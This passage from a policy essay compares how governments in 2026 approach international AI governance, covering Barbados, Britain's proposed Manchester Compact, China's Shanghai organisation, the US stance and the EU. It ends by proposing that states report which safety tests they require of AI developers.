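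The hosts were at least as interested in capacity. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that a country cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI. Participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. The summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to use AI. Participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Barbados has no frontier developers, so the initiative would need cooperation from the US and Chinese governments and a handful of companies.

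### What governments have accepted

A week later, on 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 is a promising place to try because its members include the United States, China, India and the EU. But it works by consensus and has no power over companies, so the compact would probably be another political promise unless members wrote it into law. Other governments may also ask why they should accept independent checks that Britain has not yet required at home. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law.

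China wrote most of what it wanted into the founding agreement of a new organisation, ratified the agreement and offered a headquarters. Xi presented this as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to People's Daily Online's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But China gives up little under the agreement. It gains influence over standards and new customers for its technology, and nobody has suggested that Chinese laboratories would have to admit inspectors.

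The American position is the least favourable to a new body. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month he had told reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. The two statements are compatible if he means guardrails that companies or American agencies set for themselves, but they are hard to reconcile with accepting foreign inspectors.

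The United States may also want other countries to choose sides. According to ChinaTechNews.com, it was drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps. China has told prospective members that joining its organisation will not affect their work with anyone else. A government that wants both Chinese training and American chips would prefer China's terms, but the United States may make it choose between them.

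| Government | What it has accepted | What it has only called for |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joined the measurement network and signed the Council of Europe treaty, both under President Biden | Guardrails that do not slow it down against China |
| China | Ratified the Shanghai agreement | A "just and reasonable" system of global governance |
| Britain | Joined the measurement network and signed the Council of Europe treaty | The Manchester Compact, including independent checks |
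| EU | Gave its AI Office legal powers over companies | A global deal, which it was considering in November 2026 |
| Finland, Norway and over 28 others | Varies; the EU members among them are under the AI Act | Compulsory tests before release, and perhaps an international institution |
| Barbados | Hosted the Bridgetown summit with the UN | Shared computing power and stronger institutions |

Of the governments in the table, only the EU's members have agreed to let an outside authority examine their AI companies. The group led by Finland and Norway comes closest to asking for such an authority. Its members could show they mean it by accepting examinations first, which Chesterman and Hall's plan for a coalition would allow.

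### Are overlapping bodies enough?

Several scholars expected roughly this outcome. In 2024, Klein and Patrick predicted a "regime complex", with no institution in overall charge. They thought a single agency unlikely because AI affects so many fields and the leading powers distrust each other so much.

Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues reached a similar view that year in the journal *International Affairs*. They thought a new central body would face two obstacles. States compete over AI and so have reasons not to cooperate, and international institutions are often deadlocked already. They therefore preferred to strengthen the existing institutions and coordinate them better.

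Ryan Nabil, an American policy analyst, has argued specifically against a new UN agency. Events in 2026 have strengthened his argument, because an agency for all 193 UN members would need the US government to at least tolerate it, and that government opposed even a panel of scientists.

These arguments mostly predict what governments will agree to, and those predictions have held up well. They are less convincing as reasons to be satisfied with the existing bodies. When many bodies share a job, each can leave the hardest part to another, as the table of tasks shows. The UN panel leaves testing to the institutes, the institutes rely on national law for access, and many countries have no law that grants it. Adding another body without the power to inspect would not fill that gap.

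But overlap probably did not create the gap. China set up a new organisation with its own treaty, no rival inside it and a voting rule that avoids deadlock, but its members still seem to have given it no inspectors. A central agency founded on the same terms would have the same weakness. Governments' consent is missing, and merging the existing bodies would not produce it.

Overlap can still make that consent harder to get. A government that finds one body's tests intrusive can cite its membership of another as proof that it takes AI seriously. If the measurement network asked its members to require tests before release, the Shanghai organisation could attract countries by not making the same request. But those countries might never join a single strict agency either.

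Suppose a Californian company's AI system gives wrong doses in Indonesian hospitals and several patients die. Indonesia is a founding member of the Shanghai organisation, but the United States is not, so the organisation has no authority over the company. The UN panel may discuss such cases in its next yearly report. The measurement network can suggest a better test to its members, but Indonesia was not a founding member. The EU's AI Office can question the developer if the model is on sale in Europe, but it would be acting to protect Europeans.

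Indonesia's government can protect its patients without a world regulator by banning the system once it knows what went wrong. To know that, it needs to be told by somebody with access to the developer's records, and none of these bodies has a duty to tell it. The claim that overlapping bodies leave enforcement to nobody is too strong, because countries can enforce rules in their own markets. It is more accurate for inspection and for passing on what inspections find.

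A duty to warn other countries would be much less demanding for governments than inspection, and they have already accepted one for nuclear accidents. Aviation offers another modest precedent in Article 38 of ICAO's founding convention, which requires states to notify the organisation of any departure from its standards. Huang credits this rule with creating a habit of compliance, because other states can see which standards each state has departed from.

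An AI version would require each state to report which of the agreed tests its developers must pass. Even an American government opposed to robust regulation could take part, by reporting that it requires none. Indonesia would then at least know, before its hospitals bought the system, that no one had been required to test it.
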